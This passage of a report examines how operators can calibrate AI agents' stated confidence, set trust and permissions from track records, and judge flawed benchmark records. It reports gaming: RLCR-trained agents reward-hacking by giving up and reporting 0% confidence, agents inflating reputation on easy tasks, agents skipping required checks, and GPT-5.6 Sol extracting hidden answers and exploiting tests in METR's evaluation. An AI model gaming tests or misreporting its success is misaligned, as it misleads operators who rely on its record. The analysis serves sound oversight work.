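The same kind of update can control when an agent acts alone. The agent does so only when its stated confidence reaches a threshold, and a failure counts as an error only if the agent acted alone. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.05, each error raises the threshold by 4.75 points and every other cancellation lowers it by 0.25 points. If the threshold passes 100%, the agent stops acting alone and can't make errors, so the threshold falls again. If the threshold starts at 80%, the same algebra as in the proof shows that unsupervised errors are at most 5% + 5/*T* of the first *T* cancellations, which is 5.5% after 1,000.

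This guarantee holds even if the agent's stated confidence consists of random numbers, so it gives little assurance about any particular case. The agent could fail on every group booking and still meet the guarantee by handling enough single bookings correctly. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the original guarantee as weaker than the usual kind because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

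### Do agents learn from their own failures?

Like its operator, an agent can use a record of outcomes to adjust its estimates. It can do this by reading the record in its prompt, without training that changes the model's weights. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this by offering models nine programming contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one lost $1, and declining cost nothing, so a model maximising its expected profit would accept a contract only if it put its chance of success above 50%. Before each decision, the model stated its chance of success. Its earlier decisions, code and results remained in the prompt.

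Barkan and colleagues ran 512 sequences for each model and chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, and a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract.

Every model remained overconfident through all nine contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates, accepted nearly as many contracts as before and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat, but its acceptance rate fell to about 50% by the fifth contract and its profits rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. Most models became only slightly better at identifying which tasks they could solve, and several smaller ones became worse. The extra profit came mainly from accepting fewer contracts.

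A small drop in confidence could cause such a large drop in acceptance if many of a model's estimates sat just above its threshold for accepting. Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions closely followed a threshold in its stated confidence. The models were also risk-averse, so their thresholds were above even odds.

A model can take eight results into account and still be overconfident. An operator who started at Beta(9,1) and saw four successes and four failures would lower their estimate only from 90% to 72%. GPT-4.1's almost flat estimates are harder to justify. The prompt told the models that past failures were a sign of overconfidence and that they should be more careful, so the experiment measured their response to the record and this advice together. Barkan and colleagues also had to turn off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task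 before estimating its chances.

In another experiment, they had ten models, some with reasoning on, give a new estimate after each step of a task from SWE-bench Verified. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked. They gained confidence quickly on tasks they went on to solve and more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their discrimination improved at first and then fell below where it started. Reasoning models did no better than the others. Kaddour and colleagues saw Claude's confidence collapse during the work instead, but they used a later model and harder tasks, and had a separate agent read the run so far.

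### Do agents learn whom to trust?

Agents increasingly have to judge one another. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how often an agent paid to check its teammates' work. Four agents played a series of escape-room games, each holding the answer to one arithmetic puzzle. Three ran on the model being tested, and the fourth followed a script that set when its answer would be wrong. In each round, an agent could pass, pay a coin to check a puzzle, or volunteer the full password. A wrong password killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered, the game eliminated an agent at random.

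Chen compared agents that remembered earlier games to copies that did not. The table gives the average number of checks per game, counting only games where the scripted partner was right.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
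| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60–85% when their partner was always right. These figures include checks on the whole team, not just the scripted partner. Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed how much it checked. GPT-5.4-mini checked less, but Chen reports the drop as statistically significant in the main table and as not significant in the appendix.

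An early failure reduced this effect for most models. They checked less as the partner kept succeeding, but within eleven games most still checked more than they did with a partner that had never failed. Chen includes Sonnet among the models that a first-game failure made more cautious, but its average number of checks was almost the same with the failure (2.19) as without it (2.20). Sonnet's average did rise, to 2.87, when the partner failed twice after three successful games.

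Some slowness to regain trust after a failure is reasonable. Under the beta rule, one failure followed by ten successes gives an estimate of 0.85, against 0.92 for eleven successes. The models' response to the timing of failures is harder to explain with a simple count. When the partner failed in the first two games, Opus aimed 53% of its checks at that partner, and Sonnet 57%. When it failed in the first and fifth games, the shares were 37% and 24%. An ordinary count treats the two histories alike, and one that gives recent games more weight would produce less trust after the later failure. Chen suggests that the agents carry a compressed story about their partner, and that two failures in a row fit the story that it is unreliable. The total number of checks hardly differed between the two histories, so the timing mainly changed whom the agents checked.

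Too little trust also hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least in every scenario, and 99% of its agents' deaths came from rounds in which nobody volunteered. The game penalizes hesitation heavily, but a workplace where an agent can safely wait for a person would not. Chen ran only five series per model with a reliable partner and ten for each pattern of failures, so the measured differences between models are rough estimates.

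### Giving an agent more authority as its record grows

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes tying an agent's permissions to its record. It distinguishes reputation, a public and verifiable history, from trust, which each delegator sets privately for a particular purpose. Agents that had earned little trust would face spending limits and compulsory oversight, while agents with a strong reputation would work with minimal intervention. If an agent's reputation suddenly dropped, an automatic "circuit breaker" would cancel its permissions. High-stakes work would need permission for each task, and sometimes human approval, regardless of the agent's record.

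An operator could set a spending limit by rearranging the rule for acting alone, which requires the possible loss to be below *gp*/(1 − *p*). If a success saves the airline $10, an agent with an estimated success rate of 70% could act alone where a failure would lose less than about $23. At 90%, the limit would rise to $90. A cautious operator could use the lower end of the interval instead. For Beta(35,15), that is 0.57, which gives a limit of about $13.

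A circuit breaker is harder to set. Three failures in a row lower the mean of Beta(35,15) only from 0.70 to 0.66, which might not trip the breaker. With a forgetting factor of 0.9 and a long record around 70%, the same failures lower the estimate to about 0.51. But an agent that still succeeds 70% of the time has about a 3% chance of failing any given three tasks in a row, so a breaker this sensitive would regularly cut off agents that hadn't changed.

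Chishti and colleagues add a financial penalty: agents in their marketplace put up collateral and lose some of it for poor work, and agents with little track record put up more. Their framework is a concept illustrated by an invented marketplace, and they leave open how a newcomer should build a reputation. Tomašev and colleagues also offer a framework to guide future protocols. TrustBench is closer to a tested scheme because it allows, flags or blocks actions according to a trust score, but it learns its maps in an earlier benchmarking phase. Its results therefore don't show whether it is safe to adjust an agent's authority as its record grows during use.

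Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If an agent gets 95% of easy tasks right and 50% of hard ones, and takes 95 easy tasks for every five hard ones, its overall success rate is about 93%. Separate records for easy and hard tasks would reveal its weakness on hard ones, provided that the agent doesn't decide which tasks count as hard. People have inflated their reputations too. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and by making honest sales beforehand.

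## Can training on outcomes improve an agent's stated confidence?

An operator can bring an agent's expected calibration error (ECE) close to zero by fitting a correction curve to past results, but this doesn't change how the agent's confidence ranks its episodes. Training on outcomes changes the model itself, so it could improve the ranking too. In experiments on small models it has, but by less than the fall in ECE suggests, because much of that fall comes from agents learning how often they fail overall. An operator with a record of past results already knows that rate.

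### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a rule gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights so that high-reward outputs become more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It ignores stated confidence, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. A developer who wants accurate confidence can instead reward

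1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

which is one minus the Brier score of a single forecast, with *c* the stated confidence and *Y* the outcome. By the same algebra as for a constant forecast, an agent whose true chance of success is *p* expects

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)²,

which is highest when *c* = *p*. The square is essential. With a reward of 1 − |*c* − *Y*|, an airline agent that gets 70% of cancellations right would expect 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%, so training would push it towards false certainty.

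Used alone, the squared (Brier) reward gives its maximum to an agent that fails on purpose and reports 0% confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding the usual reward for success. Its method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a reward of *Y* − (*c* − *Y*)². A calibrated agent then expects *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which rises with its chance of success, *p*. Not every proper scoring rule would work in place of the squared term. With the logarithmic score, a calibrated agent with a 50% chance of being right would average about −0.19, less than the 0 it would get for a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence.

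Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on single answers with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained it on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two passages, and removed one or both passages from two-thirds of the questions. After ordinary training, the model got 63.0% right, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same values it would get by reporting 100% confidence every time. After RLCR, it got 62.1% right, with an ECE of 0.03 and an AUROC of 0.69. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy.

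Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty helped much less, lowering its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip that analysis.

The improvement in ranking carried over to new subjects more fully than the improvement in calibration. On six other question sets, the model trained on HotpotQA had an average AUROC of 0.68, almost the same as before, but its ECE rose to 0.21, still about half that of the untrained model (0.40) and the ordinarily trained one (0.46).

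### Scoring each step against the final outcome

An agent's episode can involve dozens of steps, and several actions may be reasonable at any step, so there is often no single correct action to score against. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) used the episode's outcome instead. At every step, the agent chose an action and stated its confidence that the episode would succeed. The outcome label, *Y*, was 1 for every step of a successful episode and 0 for every step of a failed one.

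The first experiments used recorded episodes from an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct agent in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (online shopping). The model earned reward for copying the recorded action, giving a confidence figure in the right format, and making that figure accurate. The table shows the AUROC on recordings held out of training. For the last column, Hathidara statistically controlled for step number and output length.

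| Environment | Before training | After training | Step number and output length alone | After training, with those removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

After training, the most confident tenth of steps succeeded about 4.3 times as often as the average step, compared with between 1.1 and 1.6 times before training. But in two of the three environments, a formula using only the step number and output length predicted success better than the trained confidence did. Failed episodes tend to last longer, so a late step probably belongs to a failed episode. The last column shows that training also taught the model something beyond these two cues, because the same adjustment left the untrained model's confidence close to chance.

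The untrained figures also slightly understate the model's performance, because it often left out its confidence and Hathidara counted each missing report as 50%. On steps where it gave a number, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld, so part of the improvement came from reporting a confidence at all. The WebShop result is based on about 20 successful steps.

Hathidara then trained the agent live in ALFWorld. In each of 120 rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. Training reinforced the attempts and confidence reports that scored above the average for their task. Four agents each trained with a different variant of the Brier reward. A control agent earned rewards for success and correct formatting, whatever confidence it stated. Ranges in the table cover the four variants.

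| Measure | Untrained | Control | Trained on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes that succeeded | 20% | 19% | 19–20% |
| ECE, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05–0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04–0.05 |
| AUROC, first three steps | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Success in the most confident tenth of the first three steps | 49% | 47% | 56–66% |
| AUROC, first step only | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64–0.70 |
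| AUROC between attempts at the same task, first three steps | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59–0.66 |

The agent could achieve this large drop in ECE by reporting low confidence on every step. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful episodes, since failures last longer, and the agents' average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Hathidara points out that a constant forecast equal to the success rate would have an ECE near zero. Its Brier score would be 0.044 to 0.054, depending on the agent's success rate, and the trained agents scored in the same range. In the first three steps, where about 20% of steps led to success, the trained agents scored 0.137 to 0.157, slightly better than the roughly 0.16 a constant forecast would score.

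The reward explains some of the remaining overconfidence. One variant added a bonus of 0.4*c*(1 − *c*), where *c* is the stated confidence, to stop reports from collapsing to 0% or 100%. The bonus is largest at 50%, so the reward is highest for a report of (*p* + 0.2)/1.4 instead of the true chance of success, *p*. For a step with a 5% chance of success, that is about 18%. The agent trained on this variant reported 16% on average.

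### Which tasks, or which attempts?

The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the agents learned to tell success from failure, but it can come from two abilities with different uses. An airline agent might learn that group bookings usually go wrong, which would help a manager decide what to delegate. It might also learn to notice when its current attempt is going wrong, so the manager could stop that attempt or choose between several.

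In ALFWorld, the agents improved only at recognising hard tasks. Hathidara's main test, chosen in advance, compared attempts at the same task, and no variant measurably improved on it. The estimates are imprecise because each comparison used only the 7 to 13 tasks on which the untrained and trained agents each had both successes and failures.

Even before training, the agent could partly tell which tasks were hard. After three steps, its average confidence separated tasks well, with an AUROC of 0.83. If an operator had attempted only the half of the tasks with the highest early confidence, the success rate would have been 36% with the untrained agent and 35–36% with the trained ones. Training mainly made the information available sooner. In a test of 64 tasks, with random variation in its outputs turned off, the untrained agent reported exactly 50% confidence at the first step every time.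 The trained agents gave useful estimates before seeing the result of any action.

The way training groups attempts may explain this. When all six attempts at a task fail, lower confidence earns a higher reward at every step of every attempt, so the agent learns to state lower confidence on that task. It can learn to tell successful attempts from failed ones only from groups that contain both.

The TextWorld result was more hopeful but unclear. Among attempts at the same game, the trained agent's AUROC over the first three steps was 0.07 higher than the untrained agent's. The control agent seemed to do about as well, so Hathidara doesn't attribute the gain to the calibration reward. In live WebShop training, the agent succeeded in under 2% of episodes, too few to measure anything. A 14-billion-parameter version improved from 0.70 to 0.73 in ALFWorld, a change within the margin of error.

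Each variant was trained only once, and the main agent failed four times out of five. An agent that usually succeeds would be a different problem, because most of the information would come from its rare failures.

### When better calibration costs accuracy

Hathidara's agents kept their success rate, but agents that learn to search for information have sometimes become less accurate under RLCR. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives their results on SimpleQA Verified, a set of factual questions from outside the training data.

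| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Ordinary | 34.8% | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| | RLCR | 21.2% | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| | Separated | 36.6% | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 40.7% | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| | RLCR | 24.4% | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| | Separated | 40.9% | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 42.2% | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| | RLCR | 33.1% | 0.04 | 0.97 |
| | Separated | 41.8% | 0.11 | 0.93 |

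RLCR produced almost perfectly calibrated confidence but much less accurate answers. Xuan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the developer wanted. An agent that gives up on a question and reports 0% confidence has made a perfect forecast. RLCR still gives a higher expected reward for a better chance of success, but on hard questions the agent gains little by trying. A calibrated agent with a 10% chance of success has an expected reward of 0.1² = 0.01, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward. The 7B model did become more accurate on one of its two training sets, though, from 61.1% to 65.2%.

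The "separated" reward puts a wider gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. The reward is 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *c*)²) for a right answer and −β₂*c*² for a wrong one, so it is at least 1 when the answer is right and at most 0 when it is wrong. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, this simplifies to (1 + β)*Y* − β(*c* − *Y*)², which is RLCR with less weight on calibration. A calibrated agent's expected reward is then *p* + β*p*², so raising its chance of success always increases the expected reward, even when that chance is low. If β₁ and β₂ differ, reporting *p* no longer maximizes the agent's expected reward.

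With this reward, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly on SimpleQA Verified, and calibration and discrimination improved. The ECEs of 0.11 to 0.19 are still high enough to mislead an operator who takes the agent's stated confidence literally. Cutting RLCR's Brier term to a third of its weight had a similar effect, with ECEs of 0.13 to 0.20.

The agents were also tested with a commercial web-search service, which returns messier results than the Wikipedia copy. Their accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of that of ordinarily trained agents, and Xuan and colleagues report better calibration. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, was better than with ordinary training for the 3B model (0.82 against 0.66) but worse for the 4B model (0.77 against 0.83).

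### Do some tools make agents more overconfident?

Xuan and colleagues first compared two kinds of tool by giving the 3B model a search engine for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They then looked at questions that the model got wrong with no tool, with a tool, and with a tool after ordinary reinforcement learning. The table shows its average confidence in those wrong answers.

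| Tool and questions | No tool | Tool, prompted | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Search, HotpotQA | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Code, MATH-500 | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while the code interpreter made it less confident in them. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the feedback explains the difference. A faulty program often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat a page as evidence because it shares words with the question. They conclude that code interpreters keep confidence closer to accuracy than retrieval tools do.

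The direction of the change is clear, but the comparison doesn't fully support the conclusion. The model used search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so some of the difference could come from the subject rather than the tool. Confidence in wrong answers is also only part of calibration. Prompting the model to use code on MATH-500 lowered that confidence by six points but also cut accuracy from 63% to 49%.

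Task difficulty seems to affect calibration at least as much as the type of tool does. The code agent had an ECE of 0.15 on MATH-500, where it got 77% right, and 0.69 on both years of AIME, a much harder competition, where it got under 20% right. The 3B search agent had an ECE of 0.70 on HotpotQA, where it got 27% right. Training with the separated reward lowered the code agent's ECE to 0.06 on MATH-500 but only to 0.57 and 0.52 on AIME. Tools that return error messages don't guarantee that an airline agent's confidence is sound, because a refund to the wrong card can go through without an error.

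### Leaving the agent alone and training a predictor

Another option is to leave the agent as it is and fit a separate model that predicts its success. This avoids any risk to the agent's accuracy, and the agent's own word probabilities can be a good first input for the separate model. In Hathidara's recordings, the untrained model's average uncertainty about its next word predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop. In ALFWorld, it predicted success better than the confidence the model stated after training.

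*Agentic Confidence Calibration* builds on this kind of signal. Its predictor uses 48 features of a finished episode, such as its length, how the word probabilities change from step to step, how much they vary within a step, and their values at the first and last steps. Logistic regression then adds up the weighted features and converts the total into an estimated chance of success. A version that drops the less useful features did best. The researchers fitted it on up to 500 episodes per benchmark, with success labels from an LLM judge.

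| Benchmark | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, predictor | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE (expert-level questions) | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

ECE on HLE fell sharply but discrimination improved only slightly, so here too the predictor mostly learned that the agent usually fails. The paper's baseline, temperature scaling, couldn't make this correction because it moves forecasts towards or away from 50% but never across it, so its ECE on HLE was still about 0.43. Platt scaling, which can shift forecasts across 50%, would have been a stronger baseline.

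Episode length matters here, as it did in Hathidara's work. Across 3,446 episodes from seven benchmarks, a predictor using all 48 features reached an AUROC of 0.84, and one using only five features, which describe the number of steps and the amount of text, reached 0.78. Both figures are somewhat inflated because a predictor can gain by recognising which benchmark an episode came from. Within individual benchmarks, the best AUROCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.82.

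Transfer worked between similar tasks. A predictor fitted on SimpleQA had an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA, slightly better than one fitted on HotpotQA itself, but its ECE on GPQA was 0.30. On HLE, a predictor fitted on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, had an ECE of 0.50, compared with 0.03 for one fitted on HLE. Both had an AUROC of about 0.64, so the transferred predictor ranked the episodes just as well and was wrong only about the overall level of confidence. An operator could correct that level with a modest number of outcomes from their own tasks.

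The researchers also fitted a general predictor on seven benchmarks and tested it on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require planning and tool use. The general predictor had a better ECE than a predictor fitted on GAIA (0.12 against 0.14) but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233). Answering 50% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25.

Whether to train the agent or a separate predictor may depend on how much the agent's work will differ from its training tasks. Damani and colleagues compared the two approaches by training a second 7B model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, the separate predictor did nearly as well as RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.66 against 0.69, but on other subjects it fell to 0.58 while RLCR scored 0.68. On mathematics, the predictor did better, at 0.78 against 0.67. An RLCR model first trained on 500 worked examples of reasoning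 about uncertainty also reached 0.78, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 44%, against 51% without the examples.

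## When does a record of outcomes mislead?

Correction curves, calibration rewards and separate predictors all rely on the recorded outcomes being correct. If the record is wrong, they fit the agent's confidence to the errors, and a longer record only makes the operator more certain of the wrong success rate. Suppose an agent gets 80% of cancellations right, but the airline's check marks one in eight of those correct cancellations as failures. The recorded success rate is 70%. After 1,000 cancellations, the 95% confidence interval is about 67% to 73%, which excludes the true rate of 80%.

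A record of outcomes can mislead even when every entry is correct. Each result depends partly on luck, some episodes never produce a result, and the agent or its work may have changed since the record was made.

### Tests that fail correct work

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, was meant to be free of faulty tests. Engineers chose the tasks from 1,699 candidates, with three people reviewing each one. Epoch AI, a research institute, once put the share of flawed tasks at 5–10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them.

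OpenAI chose to audit tasks where a faulty test was a likely reason for failure, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%. It didn't cover 362 of the tasks, so the full share could be higher. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. The tests for one task from the code checker pylint imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a working fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description didn't mention. A task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three, and models often fixed the described bug and still failed.

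OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI investigators, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of those broken, or 27% of all public tasks. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

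These faults can't easily explain all of the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Pro. Suppose the tests for 30% of their tasks rejected every correct solution, and the agents would have passed those tasks as often as the rest if the tests had been sound. Correcting for this would raise GPT's success rate from 35% to 50%, still well below the 73% it estimated after an ordinary review, and Gemini's from 22% to 31%, against an estimate of 77%.

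Models also pass some broken tasks. The best models now pass 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, so if 30% of it is broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little and accept an incomplete fix. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI investigators in 4.1%.

Checks that compare databases have similar faults. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes one in τ-bench's banking tasks. The comparison included a log of the agent's tool calls, so an agent failed if it did everything right and then looked up a list of accounts one extra time. The developers fixed this. In the same release, they corrected the refund in one answer key from $8 to $14.50 because the key had left out a free cash-machine allowance.

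### Tests that pass unusable work

When an agent's successes are recorded as failures, the operator loses some useful automation. Recording failures as successes is usually worse, because it leads the operator to let the agent act alone.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by AI agents, without telling them who had written each one. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR estimated that they would have merged only about half of the patches that passed. METR based the adjustment on 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, which the maintainers also reviewed and accepted 68% of the time. The agents' average score was 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests after the adjustment,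 and 35 points lower before it.

Many rejections were for poor code quality, such as ignoring a project's conventions, but others were because the patch broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better.

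METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) examined 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that none were ready to merge, though four had passed the tests. METR's staff estimated that those four would take 26 minutes on average to fix. A record of passed tests may be enough for a user who wants a prototype, but a team that wants code it can merge should record merges.

A tool call that returns no error is weaker evidence than a passed test. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an airline cancellation tool that checks only whether a reservation exists. Even if the fare rules forbid cancellation, the tool cancels the reservation and returns no error.

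A benchmark can also record a success when the agent makes a mistake but the system blocks it. In a test in *PolicyGuard* (2026), an agent claimed that a gift card had a $200 balance, enough to cover a $192 fare difference, and a second model meant to check the agent's actions approved the payment. The booking system rejected it because the card's balance was too low. The database stayed unchanged, which matched the answer key, so the benchmark recorded a success.

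### Right results without the required checks

An agent can also reach the right result without checking that it is right. Suppose an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and a passenger says she booked this morning. The agent is supposed to look up the booking time, but it cancels without doing so. If she was telling the truth, the database ends up as it should.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) counted episodes that ended in the right state although the agent had skipped a required check. It used a corrected version of the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and ran six models for 200 episodes each. Among episodes in which the agent made or changed a booking, the share ranged from 8% (Qwen2.5-72B) to 17% (GPT-5-chat). The actions themselves were allowed, so these were not ordinary policy violations. Most often, the agent had failed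 to look up a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it.

To find these cases, a program worked out which lookups the policy required before each change and searched the transcript for them. One of the researchers labelled about 400 episodes by hand, and the program's results matched all the labels. A version of the program written by a different model flagged 17–20% of episodes, compared with the researcher's 7%, so the method needs to be checked against hand labels before anyone relies on it elsewhere.

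*PolicyGuide* (2026) counted individual changes instead of whole episodes. In episodes that passed, a plain agent skipped at least one required lookup for 25% of its airline changes and 48% of its retail changes.

A list of failures wouldn't have shown which agents were skipping checks. Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often a model broke the policy outright and how often it skipped a check without causing a failure. To find the skipped checks, an operator has to record checks separately or read a sample of transcripts.

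### How should a record count cheating?

An agent may pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup.

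| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The choice of figure affects how the model compares with others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, whereas 270 hours would be far ahead of both.

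Discarding the doubtful attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative about a long time horizon. Counting the doubtful attempts as failures can understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might also have succeeded honestly. But for an operator, counting them as failures is usually the right choice. If an agent closes a refund request by marking it "paid" without sending any money, the passenger has no refund, however capable the agent is. It also helps to flag the episode as cheating, so that someone can redo the calculation later. In all three estimates, any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

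### Learning the wrong lesson from bad luck

Even when the check is right and the agent is honest, the result of one episode depends partly on chance. An agent can choose well and still fail because a server was briefly down.

A record of outcomes can mislead operators who use it to pick an agent. Suppose ten agents each succeed on 70% of cancellations, and an airline tries each one on 20. The highest scorer will get about 17 right on average, or 85%. If the airline picks that agent and expects 85%, it will be disappointed, because the agent will still succeed on only about 70% of later cancellations, even though every entry in the record is correct.

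A record of outcomes can mislead the agent itself. Some agents write a short lesson after each task and read it before the next one. After an unlucky failure, such an agent may write that it should abandon a good method. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured this with 11 models, after publicly registering the method and analysis.

The study used 256 invented scenarios, each with a recurring task and two tools that cost the same. Each scenario included a log of both tools' results over their last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the worse one 50–70%. In a sample scenario, one tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. With a uniform beta prior, one more failure by the better tool lowers its estimated success rate only from 83.9% to 83.5%, still well above the other tool's 60.3%, so the failure is no reason to switch.

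The model read an account of the previous run, in which an agent had used the better tool and hit a temporary error. It then wrote a lesson, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system for agents. A new session of the same model received the full log, the previous result and the lesson, and named the tool it would use first.

With that lesson, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it was replaced by either an irrelevant note or a lesson written from a successful run. The lesson added no information about the tools beyond what was in the log and the previous result. When the previous run had succeeded, the same lesson had almost no effect, and the models chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time.

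Some of the worse choices may be defensible. In half of the scenarios, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points in those scenarios, and these were clear errors. In the other half, the log had no such statement, and the rate rose by about 18 points. Without that information, it could be reasonable to suspect that the tool was still broken. Nakayashiki treats this split as descriptive because it compares different scenarios.

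The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in these comparisons, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of about 5 and 3 points. The table shows how often the other six made the worse choice after an unlucky failure. It also covers two attempted fixes. One added a note telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known at the time. The other used the same instruction after successes and failures, and invited the writer to say so if nothing needed to change.

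| Model | Ordinary lesson | With note on judging the decision | With single instruction | Irrelevant note instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |
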